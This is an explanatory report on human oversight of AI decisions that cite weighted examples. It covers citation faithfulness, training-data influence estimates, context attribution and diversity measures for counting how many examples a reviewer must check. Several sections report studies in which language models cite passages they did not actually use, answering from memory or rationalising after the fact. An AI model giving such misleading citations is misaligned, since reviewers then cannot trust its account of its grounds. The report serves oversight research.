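# How many cited examples a human overseer can check per AI decision

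## What cited examples are and what checking them involves

Some AI systems that advise people on decisions support their advice by citing examples. A cited example may be a past case that resembles the new one, an item from the system's training data, or a passage that a search component retrieved from a collection of documents. Each example can have a weight, which is its share of the credit for the decision, and the weights for one decision sum to 1. The reviewer is the person who looks at these examples and then accepts or rejects the decision. The European AI Act mandates such human oversight for high-risk uses, as Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) note in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*.

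In an invented case, a woman asks a benefits office for help with the cost of visiting her husband in hospital. An AI system recommends refusing the claim and cites ten earlier claims, all of them refused, with weights of 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.08, 0.06, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.02. An officer has ten minutes to accept or reject the recommendation and can open the earlier files. The benefit comes from the *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning* (2023), which tests reasoning from past cases on 2,000 simulated claims, half of them eligible. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) covers thirty real disputes over automated benefit decisions, including Australia's Robodebt scheme, which a royal commission investigated, and the Dutch childcare benefits affair, over which the government resigned in 2021.

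### Examples and features

Most research on AI decision support has studied feature-based explanations rather than cited examples. A feature is one property of the input, such as the claimant's savings or the distance to the hospital. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) defines a feature-based explanation as one that scores how far each property contributed to the prediction. For the hospital claim, the officer might read "savings 0.5, distance 0.3, length of stay 0.2". An example-based explanation instead shows whole cases, with the system's prediction for each and often the true outcome. The two formats are easy to confuse because both can contain numbers that sum to 1. A feature score concerns a property of the new claim, whereas a weight on a cited example concerns somebody else's claim, which has its own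 file.

*Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) describes several kinds of example, including similar examples, the training cases closest to the new one; counterfactuals, the closest cases on which the model decides differently; influential instances, which most affected the model during training; and prototypes, which are typical of a class. To find similar examples, a system computes a distance between the new case and the stored ones and returns those with the smallest distance. The choice of distance can change which cases it returns. A distance on the raw inputs describes the data but reveals little about the model, while a distance on the model's last hidden layer also reflects what the model has learned.

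### Four checks on an earlier claim

An officer who opens one of the ten files could be checking whether it is authentic, what its outcome was, how closely it resembles the new claim, or how much it influenced the recommendation. Reading the file helps much more with some of these checks than with others.

Authenticity means that the earlier claim exists and that the system reports it correctly. Language models sometimes invent a source, misstate what a real document contains, or attribute a statement to the wrong document. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, consider invented sources relatively easy to spot. To check authenticity, the officer needs to read the original file, not only the system's summary of it.

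Checking a cited example also involves asking whether the earlier refusal was right, because a system can report a document accurately and still go wrong if the document is wrong. The officer can tell by reading a refusal that it plainly contradicts the rules, but would need a payroll record or an appeal ruling to discover that it rests on a false income figure. If the office misread its savings rule for a year, several of the ten refusals may contain the same mistake, and their agreement would add no evidence that they were right.

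An officer who knows the rules can judge whether two claims are alike by comparing their files, but the files do not show why the model treated them as alike. Poché and colleagues give the example of two objects that are both red and round, where a person may assume that colour matters when the model used shape. Where stored cases are sparse, even the nearest one may not resemble the claim being decided.

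A reader cannot tell from the output whether a cited document influenced an AI's answer. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the cited document was among those retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. In their example, a model asked for the capital of Germany answers "Berlin" and cites a document that says so. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have already had the answer and then looked for a document that agreed, and the output would be the same in both cases. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) likewise treats the causal role of cited documents as an unverified assumption.

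To detect the difference, researchers have to change the model's input. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, gave a small open model questions with five retrieved passages each and recorded which passage it cited for each sentence. They then copied four words of the model's own sentence into a passage it had not cited and ran the model again. Asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model first cited an article on Heath Ledger. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. Citations moved this way in 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Further training that rewarded correct answers did not reduce the rate.

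Wallat and colleagues had earlier reported unfaithful citation rates of up to 57%, but they used a different model and a looser scoring method, so the figures are hard to compare. The test also detects only one kind of failure, citations driven by matching words. Still, finding these citations required a second run of the model, and the officer has only the files. Whether a weight of 0.40 measures influence depends on how the system computes it.

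### What counts as success

Verification success means rejecting the AI's wrong decisions and accepting its right ones. Researchers can measure it only where they know the correct answer. Accepting a wrong decision is called over-reliance, and overall accuracy can hide a great deal of it. If the AI is right on 90 claims out of 100, an officer who accepts every decision without opening a file is also right 90 times but catches none of the ten errors.

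Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, use the same arithmetic to argue for a balanced score. They sort answers into four groups, according to whether the AI was right and whether a rater who saw no justification judged the answer correctly. Their score is the average, over the four groups, of raters' accuracy once they do see the justification:

v_bal = (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP) / 4

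The rater who saw no justification accepted the wrong answers in FP and rejected those in TN. The same rater rejected the right answers in FN and accepted those in TP. Somebody who accepts every answer scores 0 on FP and TN and 1 on FN and TP, which averages to 0.5, no better than guessing. In a small test with 19 undergraduates and 40 answers to competition-level mathematics problems, people judged 83.6% of answers correctly without the justification and 80.9% with it. Those justifications were worked reasoning, so the result is only indirect evidence about cited cases.

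Many studies measure something easier to collect, such as trust, confidence, how clear people find an explanation, or how well they can predict what the AI will do. None of these reliably shows which design best helps people catch the AI's errors. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of meals with a simulated AI's explanations, which either showed four similar meals or listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. Participants who had to predict the AI's verdict on the fat content trusted and preferred the example meals. Participants who had to judge the fat content themselves with the AI's help trusted and preferred the ingredient lists, but they recognised the AI's errors better with the example meals.

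Perceived usefulness has a similar weakness. Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) overwhelmingly named the underlying evidence as their most useful source of information, whether the AI's advice was right or wrong. Agreement with the AI can mislead too. In exploratory results from *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations led people to follow the AI more often, but much of the increase came on wrong predictions, and accuracy hardly changed.

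### The verifiability argument

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations often disappoint because they help a decision-maker only to the extent that they let that person verify the AI's answer. "Help" here means complementary performance, in which the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

The argument starts from tasks that are much easier to check than to solve. Finding a way out of a maze may take an exhaustive search, but if the AI draws a path, a person can trace it to see whether it works. NP-complete problems are similar, since finding a solution can take exponential time but checking a proposed one is fast. When checking is easy, a person can keep the AI's right answers and solve only the problems it gets wrong. The pair can then do better than the person would alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person.

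Most explanations, however, describe how the AI reached its answer, and Fok and Weld give two reasons this seldom exposes an error. The AI may reach a wrong answer for a credible reason, as when it labels a hostile film review positive and highlights the real praise in the opening lines. And when it reaches a correct answer for a bad reason, a reader who notices the flaw either rejects that answer or has to solve the problem from scratch.

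Their evidence is a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanation made verification possible in five, and all five showed complementary performance. In another 21, the explanation did not make verification possible and there was no complementary performance. The last three, one of which used nearest neighbours to explain image classifications, did show complementary performance, but people did as well with only the AI's answer and its confidence score. The pattern is hard to dismiss, but it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction because the people who sorted the studies already knew the results.

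On this account, verifiability comes in degrees, and a check may settle a question in only one direction. A broken path in the maze shows that this path fails, but a good one may exist elsewhere. Fok and Weld also imagine an AI that names the nearest of three exits, and they conjecture that people would need to see the shortest path to each one. Similarly, in the benefits case, ten refusals can show that the office has turned down claims like this one, but they cannot show that it never granted a claim that was even more similar. An officer would also want to see the closest granted claims.

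The argument also makes influence the least pressing of the four checks. Fok and Weld hold that, for a single decision, whether a person can use an explanation to check the result matters more than whether it reflects the AI's actual reasoning. If the claim with weight 0.40 is genuine, was rightly decided and matches the claim under review in every respect that the rules mention, it supports a refusal whether or not the model used it. Influence matters more to someone who wants to know how the system will treat the next hundred claims.

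The main objection comes from Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), who argue in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an explanation can help without revealing the right answer. They value an explanation by how much it improves decisions. An ideal reasoner who already knew how the facts of a case relate to the truth would gain nothing from it, since the system computes the explanation from those facts and its own prediction. People aren't ideal reasoners, so an explanation can help them by drawing their attention to facts they had overlooked or alerting them that the AI is unreliable on cases of this type, even if it proves nothing.

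A study by Chen and colleagues gives some support. Its 26 participants predicted incomes and classified biographies. For each case they saw either feature scores or two similar training cases with the AI's predictions and the true labels. The similar cases reduced over-reliance, partly because they helped participants notice when a prediction was unreliable. However, the sample was small and skewed heavily towards people with machine-learning experience, and an earlier study by Wang and Yin had found that examples were worse than feature scores at helping people rely on AI appropriately.

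Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, in which showing two nearest-neighbour reviews raised accuracy by 8 percentage points and highlighting randomly chosen words raised it by 7. The gain from random highlights fits poorly with the idea that the explanations helped by revealing information. It fits better with Fok and Weld's point that explanations of any quality can lead people to follow the AI, which helps when the AI is more accurate than they are. On present evidence, cited examples may work as proof or as warning, and a measure of verification success would count both.

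### What lay users said about similar cases

*EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews in which 32 people without technical training looked at paper mock-ups of AI explanations for tasks such as pricing a house or predicting diabetes. Many used similar examples to verify the AI's decision. "It's like a proof for my final decision," one said. Another was surprised by the AI's price and wanted to see similar houses before judging again. A third said that reading about a patient much like herself "kind of got me in the gut", which describes her trust in the prediction but is not evidence that it was right.

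In the same interviews, one participant did not like being shown similar patients because "I need to read other people's status, read their records", and another asked for a table with the important features highlighted. Several people were also confused when similar cases had different outcomes. Showing only cases that agree could remove that confusion, but it would also hide disagreement among close cases, which should make an officer hesitate. Jin and colleagues recorded what people said about mock-ups and did not test whether anyone caught more errors.

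### The review budget

Each check uses some of the review budget, which is the time a reviewer has for one decision. Faas and colleagues gave 12 people with grading experience 20 minutes to oversee an AI's marks on 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most started regrading everything themselves and concluded that this couldn't be done. They then proposed checking only a subset, such as the answers with zero or full marks.

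The benefits officer faces the same choice within a single decision. In ten minutes, the officer can spend one minute on each of the ten claims, or a little over three minutes on each of the three with the most weight, which together carry 70% of the total. Because the weights are so unequal, the ten claims are also in some sense fewer than ten, and an effective number measures how many fewer. How many weighted examples can a reviewer check well within a given review budget?

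## Where the weights on cited examples come from

The number of cited examples an overseer can check per decision depends on the examples' weights, which depend on how the system computes them. A system that decides by comparing cases takes its weights from similarity scores. For a trained model, researchers estimate how much each training item influenced the output. A language model that cites retrieved passages usually produces no weights, so someone has to measure them. All of these methods have settings that change breadth, which is how widely a decision's weight spreads over its cited examples.

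### Similarity scores

A nearest-neighbour method predicts the outcome of a new case from the most similar stored cases. In the plain version, every neighbour has equal weight. If the designer sets the number of neighbours to ten, each gets a weight of 0.1, whatever the claim. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (Chen and Shah, 2018) also covers kernel regression, which can give closer cases more weight. Chen and Shah point out that random forests and boosted decision trees amount to weighted nearest-neighbour methods that learn their own distance. Prototype models compare the new case with a small set of typical cases rather than the whole store, but they can turn similarity into weights in the same way.

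One common conversion is the softmax. It divides each score s by a setting called the temperature, T, raises e to that power, and divides the result by the total for all the examples:

w_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

For three cases with scores of 3, 2 and 1, the weights come out as follows.

| Temperature | Score 3 | Score 2 | Score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
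| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.23 |

If all three cases are refusals, the system recommends refusal at every temperature, and only the apparent number of grounds changes. If the closest case is a refusal and the other two are grants, the system recommends refusal by a wide margin at temperature 1 and a narrow margin at temperature 2, but recommends a grant at temperature 3.

When the neighbours' vote makes the decision, a weight of 0.40 means the case contributed 40% of that vote, so the officer doesn't need to check its influence separately. Some systems show neighbours next to a decision made by another model, and there the weight measures only resemblance. Chen and Shah suggest looking at the neighbours of wrongly predicted cases to see whether the designer chose the features and the distance measure badly.

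### The influence of training items

Training data attribution estimates how a model's output would change if one item had been missing from its training data, or had counted for more or less. The direct way is to remove the item, retrain the model and compare, but with a million training items this would take a million retrainings. Influence functions approximate the result from a single trained model. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, give the standard formula for a training item's influence on a query:

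influence = g_queryᵀ H⁻¹ g_train

Each g is a gradient, which lists how the error on an example would change if each model parameter changed slightly. H describes the curvature of the training error. Roughly, an item scores highly when training on it would improve the model's result on the query.

In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) work with groups of training items instead. They draw random, overlapping subsets of the training data. For each subset, they fit a small adjustment to the model's internal activations that imitates the effect of training on that subset. For a new query, they apply each adjustment in turn and record how the error changes. They then look for item scores that add up to the recorded changes. A penalty on the total size of the scores pushes many of them to exactly zero. The method assumes that the effects of separate items add up.

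Scores of this kind are rough estimates. To test LoRIF, Li and colleagues removed 50 items one at a time from a training set of 1,024 and retrained a small language model repeatedly. The rank correlation between the measured effects and the scores was 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement. The scores also depend on which of the model's parameters are used to compute them. Li, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* that, in an image generator, gradients from earlier layers tended to be best at finding training images in the same style, while particular attention components were best at finding images with the same background.

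Repetition can also hide a document's influence. If ten training documents state the same rule, removing one hardly changes the output because nine remain. Each document can then score close to zero even though the ten together determined the answer. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses invented facts, so the model can only have learned a fact from the documents that state it. The paper reports that redundant documents and distractors lower attribution performance.

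### Negative influence

An influence score is negative when the item pushed against the output. Suppose three past claims have scores of +5, −4 and +1 for a recommendation to refuse. Dividing each score by their sum, 2, gives 2.5, −2 and 0.5, which do not work as shares because two of them fall outside the range 0 to 1. Using absolute values gives shares of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, while using only the positive scores gives 0.83 and 0.17. Depending on the method, the officer could see three examples, two of them with substantial weight, or two examples, one with most of the weight.

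Using absolute values keeps the opposing claim on the list, but an officer can't see its direction unless the display also shows the sign. In Dagli and colleagues' signed scores for photographs, the training images with the most positive scores for a cat were other cats, and those with the most negative scores tended to be dogs or deer. An officer reviewing a refusal has good reason to read the claim that counted against refusing.

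Dropping negative scores also assumes that the signs are right. In another test, Dagli and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on text that included copies of benchmark mathematics problems, then checked whether attribution methods could find the copy of each problem. In one of the models, a gradient-based method called LoGRA ranked 15 of the 45 copies near the very top, gave 12 large negative scores and put the other 18 close to zero. In those 12 cases, a list limited to positive scores would have left out an exact copy of the problem being answered.

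### How concentrated measured influence is

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, first applied influence functions to language models of up to 52 billion parameters. They scanned more than five million passages of training text. For most queries, the highest influence scores followed a power law, so each doubling of the score cut the number of passages above it by a roughly constant factor. In a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the positive influence, depending on the query. One percent of five million is 50,000 passages, far more than an overseer could read for one decision.

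No single passage had much influence on the model's answers. A score of 1 means that adding one more copy of the passage to the training data would multiply the probability of the answer by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight queries in the main analysis had a passage that scored above 1. Grosse and colleagues concluded that the model had learned these answers from many passages together. They counted only positive influence and called this a very crude measure, because small random influences would largely cancel out if negative ones were also counted.

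Dagli and colleagues report much shorter lists for models they trained from scratch, and long lists for models fine-tuned on four instruction and safety datasets. The Gini coefficient in the table ranges from 0, when all shares are equal, to almost 1, when one item has the entire total.

| Training data | Scores at zero | Gini coefficient | Weight held by top 10% | Median number of non-zero scores |
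|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, four models | about 100% | 0.988 to 0.998 | 100% | 53 to 56 |
| FLAN | 67% | 0.80 | 82% | 32,873 |
| Alpaca | 68% | 0.89 | 90% | 16,732 |
| Tulu | 60% | 0.78 | 80% | 36,014 |
| SafeRLHF | 68% | 0.12 | 18% | 80,672 |

A reviewer might get through a list of about 55 items in an afternoon, but the length of the list depends heavily on the method. Dagli and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty on the scores enforces sparsity, and a weaker penalty would generally leave more items on the list. It is also unclear whether these are the right 55. The scores predicted the behaviour of retrained models better than rival methods did, but the correlations were only 0.16 to 0.18. Further training on the top-ranked items had the expected effect, relative to training on random items, in ten of twelve comparisons, but the differences were mostly tiny.

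The SafeRLHF row looks unreliable. If 68% of the scores are zero, the top tenth of all items must hold at least 31% of the weight, so the reported 18% probably covers only the non-zero scores. That run also used just five subsets, which allow at most 32 combinations of membership. The method cannot separate items that share a combination, so many of the 251,963 items would look equally influential even if they were not.

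Reviewers read only the top of a list, but a measure of breadth uses the whole list. Li and colleagues evaluate LoRIF with a test for each. Their whole-distribution test trains models on 100 random halves of the data, adds up the scores of the items in each half, and checks whether the totals predict which models do better on the query. Their top-k test trains the finished model for one step on only the k highest-scoring items and measures how much more probable the target output becomes. On a small model, gradient-based methods that did well on one test also did well on the other, but a similarity-based method did not fit this pattern.

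The whole-distribution test requires retraining, which would have taken too much compute for the models of 7 and 70 billion parameters, so the results for those models provide little evidence about breadth. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the best version of LoRIF had a top-k score of 0.39%, compared with 0.18% for LoGRA, using 48 items at a time. Claude Haiku 4.5, used as a judge, rated the relevance of LoRIF's single top item at about 3 out of 5 on both models. A reviewer who opened only that item would often find something loosely related to the output.

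### Weights for retrieved passages

A language model that cites retrieved passages normally attaches a marker to a sentence without giving the passage a weight. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to measure a weight, which is to delete part of the prompt and see how the probability of the original answer changes. With five passages, this takes six runs, one with the full prompt and one with each passage deleted. Scoring every word of a long prompt could take thousands. Liaw and colleagues prove that if a model's output varies smoothly enough as parts of the prompt fade out, the number of runs needed depends on the accuracy required and not on the length of the prompt.

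*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) turns these measurements into weights by taking the drop in log-probability after each deletion, setting negative drops to zero and dividing each by the total. Suppose deleting each of five passages in turn gives drops of 1.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0 and −0.3. The weights are then 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0. The method counts a passage as supporting the answer if its weight is at least an equal share, here 0.2, so only the first two qualify.

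After the division, the weights no longer show how large the drops were. Drops of 0.012, 0.006 and 0.002 also give weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, although deleting any one passage would have made almost no difference. The drops may be this small because the passages repeat each other, as with redundant training documents, or because the model already knew the answer.

*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested whether models answered from memory by changing a fact, typically a date, in every retrieved passage and asking the question again. A model that still gave the original date could not have taken it from the passages. On the main set of questions, six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters did this for 1.2% to 15.7% of testable claims. The rate depends on the size of the change. For one model, it was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years off and 16.3% when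 it was more than a century off. These models are small by current standards, but within one family, larger models tended to have higher rates.

Citations did not show whether a claim came from memory or from the passages, because the four larger models cited a passage for 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory. Scores from deleting single passages helped only a little. Given one claim of each kind, these scores would tell the two apart 54% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Comparing the model's predictions with and without all the passages, at the exact word in dispute, told them apart 79% of the time on average.

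### Past decisions that push the other way

When the retrieved passages are past decisions, each contains both the facts of a case and its recorded outcome. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of the facts and the outcomes separately. They paraphrased nine public policies, such as Airbnb's refund rules, and chose 65 requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied. They placed three near-copies next to each request, with details changed so that the facts called for approval or for denial. They then switched or removed the recorded outcomes without changing the facts.

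Switching the three outcomes from denial to approval raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also followed the recorded outcomes, but Yao and colleagues detected no such effect in Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra or GPT-6.1 Sol. The effect on DeepSeek fell to 22 points when they warned it that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria decide the outcome.

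The facts of the cases had the opposite effect when the outcomes were hidden. All six Claude and GPT models approved less often, by 13 to 41 points, when the cases called for approval than when they called for denial. In one request, an Airbnb guest wanted a refund because the hot water ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek approved the refund in all six runs when the request appeared next to weaker complaints, such as a shower head that sprayed slightly to one side. It approved the refund in none of the runs with stronger complaints, such as a flat with no running water, and called the problem a minor inconvenience. The results fit two explanations. The model may infer from strong cases what the new request lacks, or strong cases may raise its standard for approval.

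These effects can combine in a way that a reviewer would not expect. DeepSeek approved 51.5% of the time with no past cases, but only 40.0% of the time with three cases that both deserved approval and had received it. On average, these cases pushed the model away from approval, but a reviewer who opened the files would naturally assume the opposite, because the cases were similar, correctly decided and all seemed to favour approval. If the model approved anyway, a deletion test could well give them negative scores, and a list showing only positive weights would omit them.

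Errors in the records can also spread to a model's decisions. When a keyword search chose the cases from a store, reversing every recorded outcome moved DeepSeek's decisions 25 points towards the wrong outcomes, or 16 points if the store held no near-copies of the request. Opus and Sol did not detectably follow the reversed outcomes. However, showing them cases with correct outcomes lowered Opus's agreement with human judges by 20 points and Sol's by 15, compared with showing them no cases.

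These figures may overstate the effects on ordinary claims. Yao and colleagues selected close calls and wrote the past cases themselves with an AI assistant. When they showed DeepSeek cases written for a different request under the same policy, the effect of the recorded outcomes fell from 40 points to 6, which was too small to detect reliably. The effect of the facts fell from 30 points to 17.

The benefits officer still cannot tell from ten refused claims whether each one moved the recommendation toward approval or refusal. If the refused claims had much weaker facts than the new claim, they may have made it look stronger while their recorded refusals counted against it. Finding out would require rerunning the decision without each claim in turn, and again with that claim's outcome hidden. Each kind of rerun would need repeating several times, since DeepSeek approved the hot-water refund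 in three of six runs with no past cases.

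## Measures of how many examples matter

An effective number measures how many examples a system's weights amount to. It is the number of equally weighted examples that would be as spread out as the actual list. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) describes it as the number of types in an imaginary, perfectly balanced collection that is as diverse as the real one.

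"As spread out" can mean several things, and the choice of meaning can make one list look broader or narrower than another. Three invented lists show the differences:

- List A has four examples with a weight of 0.25 each.
- List B has one example with a weight of 0.5 and fifty with a weight of 0.01 each.
- List C has five examples with weights of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625 and 0.0625.

### The Hill family

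The standard measures come from ecology, where researchers use them to compare the diversity of habitats. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (Liu, Janowicz and Karimi, 2026) gives the example of two forests with 1,000 trees each. The first has ten species with 100 trees each, and the second has 900 trees of one species and 100 of another. Counting species gives 10 for the first forest and 2 for the second. A measure that also accounts for how evenly the trees are divided among species gives 10 and about 1.2.

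Both answers come from a formula that the ecologist Mark Hill published in 1973. Applied to a list of examples with weights p_i, it is:

D_q = (Σ p_i^q)^(1/(1−q))

The order, q, controls how much the small weights matter. At order 0, every weight above zero contributes 1 to the sum, so the result is the plain count. At order 2, the result is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, which is the inverse Simpson number. The formula breaks down at order 1, where the exponent would be 1 divided by 0, but as q approaches 1 the result approaches the exponential of the Shannon entropy:

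D_1 = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

This is the entropy number, also called perplexity. As q grows without limit, the result approaches 1 divided by the largest weight. *The Leinster-Cobbold diversity index as a criterion for sub-clustering* (2025) treats these four orders as enough in practice.

| Order | Measure | List A | List B | List C | Hospital claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plain count | 4 | 51 | 5 | 10 |
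| 1 | Entropy number | 4 | 14.1 | 3.7 | 6.2 |
| 2 | Inverse Simpson number | 4 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| Infinity | 1 divided by the largest weight | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |

When the weights are equal, every order gives the same number. Otherwise, the number falls as the order rises. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a book on the mathematics of these measures, covers this general property. The number falls the most for List B, from 51 to 2. At order 2, List B's top example contributes 0.25 to the sum of squares, and the other fifty contribute 0.005 in total.

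The fifty small weights have much more effect on the entropy number. One example holds half of list B's weight, and fifty examples share the other half. The entropy number is the number of halves times the geometric mean of the number of examples in each, or 2 × √(1 × 50) = 14.1. Order 1 is the only order that separates breadth within groups from breadth between them in this way.

Lists A and B have almost the same inverse Simpson number, 4 and 3.9, but the four heaviest examples hold all of the weight in list A and only 53% in list B. An officer who knew only the inverse Simpson numbers would wrongly expect the two lists to take about the same amount of work.

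### The same formulas in other fields

*Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (Martino and Elvira, 2026) traces these formulas through several fields. Political scientists use order 2 to calculate the effective number of parties from vote shares. If fifty-one parties split the vote like list B, the country would have 3.9 effective parties. Grigorii Golosov's alternative formula, which compares each party with the largest one, gives 2.9. Investors also use order 2 to count the effective positions in a portfolio.

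Statisticians use the formulas in importance sampling, a Monte Carlo method. They want an average under one probability distribution but can only draw samples from another, so they weight each sample to correct for the mismatch. The effective sample size is roughly the number of samples drawn directly from the first distribution that would give an equally precise answer. Its exact value is usually impossible to compute, so statisticians most often use the inverse Simpson number of the weights instead.

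Martino and Elvira tested this substitute in simulations of 1,000 samples that were simple enough for them to estimate the true value. When the two distributions had different means, order 4 came closest to that value, and order 2 gave too high a number. When they had different spreads, the best order was about 7.6.

Martino and Elvira also tried the measures on a problem closer to counting grounds. An earlier analysis had selected 16 of 122 features as important for predicting how arousing a sound recording is. They turned the features' contributions to the model's fit into weights. The entropy number of those weights was 10, the inverse Simpson number was 5 and the inverse of the largest weight was 3.

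Higher orders did better in one use and order 1 in the other. Neither result is strong evidence about cited examples, since the simulations involved no reader and the features came from a single dataset. An order that suits statisticians or ecologists needs separate evidence before an overseer relies on it, and experiments with reviewers would have to test whether any order predicts how well people check.

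### Five conditions for a sound count

Martino and Elvira give five conditions that a count based only on weights should meet:

1. Changing the order of the examples does not change the count.
2. With n examples, the highest possible count is n, and equal weights reach it.
3. The lowest possible count is 1, and a list reaches it when one example has all the weight.
4. No other lists reach the highest or the lowest count.
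5. Repeating a list several times, and dividing the weights to match, multiplies the count by the number of repetitions.

Every Hill number above order 0 meets all five. The plain count fails the fourth because any list without zero weights gets the maximum, however unequal the weights are. This matters for influence scores, which are noisy estimates and may rarely be exactly zero. Hurley and Rickard (*Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, 2008) consider a count of non-zero values completely inappropriate for noisy data. Ignoring values below a cut-off can help, but the result then depends heavily on the cut-off.

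The fifth condition excludes some measures that look reasonable. Martino and Elvira built one from the distance between a list's weights and equal weights. If three of five examples have a weight of one third each and the other two have zero, this measure gives 1.9, even though three examples share all the credit.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* counts the passages that have at least an equal share of the weight. Applied to examples, this rule fails the fourth condition because it gives 1 for weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The count also depends on how many useless examples are on the list. An equal share of list B is about 0.02, so only the top example qualifies. If the system retrieves another 49 examples and gives them zero weight, an equal share drops to 0.01 and the count rises from 1 to 51.

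Golosov's formula also meets the five conditions, so they don't single out the Hill family. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) reports a stricter set of requirements from ecology, including that the diversity of a whole should follow from the sizes and diversities of its separate parts. If every type counts as completely different from every other, only Hill numbers satisfy all of these requirements.

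The numbers of orders 2 and infinity can also be explained with random draws. Suppose an auditor draws examples at random, each with a probability equal to its weight, and puts each one back. The order-2 number (inverse Simpson) is the average number of pairs the auditor must draw to get a pair with the same example twice. For list B, a pair matches with a probability of 0.255, so the average is 3.9 pairs, and 98% of the matches are the top example drawn twice. The order-infinity number is the average number of single draws needed to get the heaviest example, which is two for list B. Neither number is a natural estimate of how much an officer must read, because an officer reads down a list and has no reason to draw the same file twice.

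High counts can also mislead. Martino and Elvira point out that equal weights, which give the highest count, can occur when every sample in a sampling run lies far from where it should. Likewise, four equally irrelevant claims would have an effective number of 4.

### What each number guarantees about coverage

Coverage is the total weight of the examples that the reviewer has checked. The coverage number is the fewest examples whose weights reach a chosen share, such as 90%. Adding up the weights from heaviest to lightest until they reach that share gives this number. The 90% coverage number is 4 for list A, 41 for list B, 4 for list C and 7 for the hospital claim.

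Anyone with the full list can do this directly. Someone with only an effective number, perhaps from a supplier's report, can still work out limits on the coverage number.

The inverse Simpson number gives a lower limit. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the sum of k weights is at most k times the sum of their squares. The squares of the top k weights cannot add up to more than the squares of all the weights, which add up to 1/D_2. Therefore:

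coverage of the top k examples ≤ √(k / D_2)

If the inverse Simpson number is 40, four examples can cover at most √(4/40), or 32%. By the same inequality, the number of examples needed for 90% coverage is at least 0.81 times the inverse Simpson number. A high enough inverse Simpson number therefore means that the list is too broad to check in the time available.

A low inverse Simpson number does not prove that a list is narrow enough. If 5,000 examples with a weight of 0.0001 each replace the fifty small ones in list B, the inverse Simpson number rises only from 3.9 to 4.0, while the coverage number rises from 41 to 4,001. The same construction works for almost any inverse Simpson number D_2, with one example given a weight of 1/√D_2 and the rest split among any number of tiny weights. The exception is a list where one example has the great majority of the weight. If the inverse Simpson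 number is below about 1.23, the top two examples must cover at least 90%.

The largest weight gives a similar lower limit. No example can weigh more than 1/D_∞, so k examples cover at most k/D_∞. The two numbers constrain each other, since the inverse Simpson number lies between D_∞ and its square. (Martino and Elvira print the upper limit as twice D_∞, but the inequality they start from gives the square.)

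Entropy puts an upper limit on how many examples it takes to hold 90% of the total weight. The entropy, H, is the weighted average of −ln p, where p is an example's weight. Examples for which −ln p is at least 10H can hold at most a tenth of the total weight, because otherwise they alone would push the average above H. The remaining examples hold at least 90%. Each of them weighs more than e^(−10H), so their number is less than e^(10H), the entropy number raised to the tenth power.

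For list A, this upper limit is about a million examples. The plain count gives a much tighter limit. The top k of n examples hold at least k/n of the weight, so covering 90% of the weight never takes more than 90% of the examples, rounded up.

| 90% coverage | List A | List B | List C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least, from the inverse Simpson number | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Actual coverage number | 4 | 41 | 4 |
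| At most, from the plain count | 4 | 46 | 5 |
| At most, from the entropy number | about 1 million | 320 billion | about 441,000 |

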